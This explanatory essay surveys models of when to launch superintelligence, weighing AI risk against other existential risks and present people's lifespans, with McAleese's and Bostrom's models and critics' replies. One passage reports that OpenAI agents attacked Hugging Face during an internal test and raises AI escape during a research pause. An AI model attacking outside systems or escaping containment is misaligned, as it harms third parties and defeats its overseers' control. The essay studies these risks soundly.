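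| AI risk falls each year by | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for present people's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its value | None | None |
| 1% | 88 years | None |
| 10% | 30 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 7 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly and soon becomes unnecessary if it improves very quickly, so the two columns differ most when safety improves steadily over decades.

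### What does a year of delay buy?

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by one percentage point. He compared that reduction with the 0.003 per cent annual risk from state risks such as natural disasters, natural pandemics and nuclear war. A year's delay would therefore reduce the risk from AI by roughly 300 times as much as it added to the others. He thought humanity could wait 1,000 years without much harm if these were the only other dangers.

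McAleese's conclusion is less firm once he includes synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unforeseen inventions. Ord's estimates of these risks add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that if these risks exceed the risk from AI, or are growing, developing AI sooner might reduce the total risk. He still thinks one more year of delay would probably help, but that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not.

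Comparing the totals is misleading, though, because the decision depends on how much a delay changes each risk. Spread evenly over a century, an 8 per cent risk is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the yearly improvement he expects in AI safety. Even if safety research progressed at a tenth of the rate he guesses, a year's delay would still reduce the total risk slightly.

The other risks may not be spread evenly over time, however. Suppose a new kind of synthetic biology would bring a one in 30 risk of catastrophe all at once, and a safe superintelligence could prevent it. Waiting until after the technology arrived would cancel the benefit of nearly two years of progress on AI safety at McAleese's rate. That could justify launching the superintelligence slightly earlier if the technology were imminent, but not rushing to avoid a danger that might be decades away.

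His estimate of one percentage point a year is the weakest part of the comparison. He offered it as a reasonable guess at the average rate of progress, and noted that it implies the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He expected the easiest discoveries to come first, but he also thought more researchers would join the field and their work would become more relevant as AI approached superintelligence. He assumed these effects would roughly cancel out.

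### Bostrom's case for a short pause late

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within a century or so. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

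In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

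The 97 per cent figure applies only if waiting is not an option. Bostrom's next model allows waiting, and if the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 15.5 years. In that model, launching immediately at 95 per cent risk is best only if safety research makes no progress.

He then considers when a pause would be most useful. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, which removes nearly half of it. Over the following five years, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter.

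If AGI already existed and had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best pause in this scenario would be about 16 months. If AGI were ten years away, the best course in the model would be to reach it as fast as possible and then pause for the same length of time. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These versions of the model also account for people valuing near years more than distant ones, disliking large gambles and enjoying life more after AGI.

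A late pause has other advantages. If the leading developer uses up its lead to make its AI safer, no government needs to enforce anything, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. An early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered more. But Bostrom also says that any company's lead is probably a few months at most, so a 16-month pause would require its rivals to agree.

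A system can also do harm during a pause before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If an AI could escape while researchers were studying it, reaching AGI quickly to study it would be much riskier than the model assumes. Bostrom's assumption of rapid early progress is also untested, since nobody has had an AGI to study.

### Whose survival should count?

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. His new paper leaves this long-term perspective for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions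 as mere calculations, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores their other preferences. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the risk first, though he doesn't ask for everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban. He fears that politicians or AI executives will treat Bostrom's paper as a guide to policy.

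Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth examining separately. The 97 per cent threshold shows when launching would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also said that analysing how a choice would affect people's interests does not settle who should make it. The paper states that it does not support any particular policy.

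One critic compared a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model treats the two as equally good. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the plan, because the survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes.

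The critic's example is effective against the simplest model, but a stronger reason for caution is how quickly the result changes when people care a little about those who come after them. The same critic reran Bostrom's model with an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. The best launch date for people alive today was eight months away. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk from AI from 19 to 6 per cent. They would still expect to live about another 1,000 years. (The critic also found an error in Bostrom's results. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 31 years, not 14.)

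In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) are far more cautious than Bostrom. They ask what a benevolent planner acting for all humanity would do about AI that could replace every worker. If people cannot eliminate the risk of extinction, the planner may prefer not to build it. The result reverses only if greater wealth can increase people's well-being without limit. Bostrom counts centuries of extra life as well as wealth, which probably explains much of the difference. He cites a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

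Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments that didn't require AGI would narrow the disagreement, because present people would then lose less by waiting. He says such treatments could postpone the best launch date considerably, but one critic complained that he never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

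He also points out that a nuclear war or a pandemic could ruin the lives of people now alive even if humanity later recovered. Because *h* covers only existential catastrophes, it understates a purely selfish person's reason to hurry. But these disasters change the calculation for humanity's survival only if they make a later existential catastrophe more likely.

### What if the model's assumptions fail?

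The timing rule favours waiting only if *p* falls, and a delay doesn't guarantee that. If companies keep making chips and improving algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team. Either effect could leave *p* higher after the pause than before it.

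A war during the delay could also increase the risk from AI. McAleese notes that worse relations between countries would intensify their competition and make agreements harder to keep. Even a war that killed far too few people to count towards *h* might therefore end the halt and restart the race under worse conditions.

The possibility that somebody breaks the halt is also a state risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a secret project launches a superintelligence, and that if one is launched, it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, more than five times Ord's figure for everything except AI, so AI could still be the greatest danger during a badly enforced halt.

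People might also keep postponing the launch after waiting stopped being useful. Bostrom suggests that if leaders are always healthy enough to expect decades more life, each generation of them may find its own reason to delay. In the example where the best wait is 48 years, a permanent ban would eventually be worse than launching at once, unless people found some other way to reduce *h*.

People might well find a way to reduce *h* without superintelligence. Better vaccines, air filtration and arms control could all help, and waiting longer would then be safer. Holding AI back might also slow some of the other dangers, since AI helps researchers design organisms and would probably speed up the invention of new weapons.

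But AI could raise *h* before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom lists bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political chaos and war among the dangers that systems close to AGI might increase. He argues that this is a reason to keep a late pause short. In the scenario where the best pause was 16 months, it would fall to under seven months if people's death rate doubled once AGI became available. In the earlier example, the wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival would fall from 48 years to about 18 if systems close to AGI raised *h* to five times Ord's rate.

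The same dangers could be a reason to stop AI earlier, a possibility Bostrom's argument doesn't fully address. If governments halted AI before it could help people make weapons, *h* might stay near its present level and they could accept a long delay. If they halted it just afterwards, people would live with more dangerous tools without the superintelligence that might defend against them. Stopping earlier would be safer, but governments would have to act before the danger was obvious.

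Finally, surviving the arrival of superintelligence might not end the other risks. An AI that did what its owners wanted could leave rival governments with nuclear weapons and help them invent worse ones. In the timing rule, *h* should therefore be only the part of the yearly risk that AI would remove. If AI removed half of it, the best wait in the example would rise from 48 to about 61 years. If AI left the other risks as high as before, waiting would not add to people's exposure to them, and people should wait as long as *p* kept falling.
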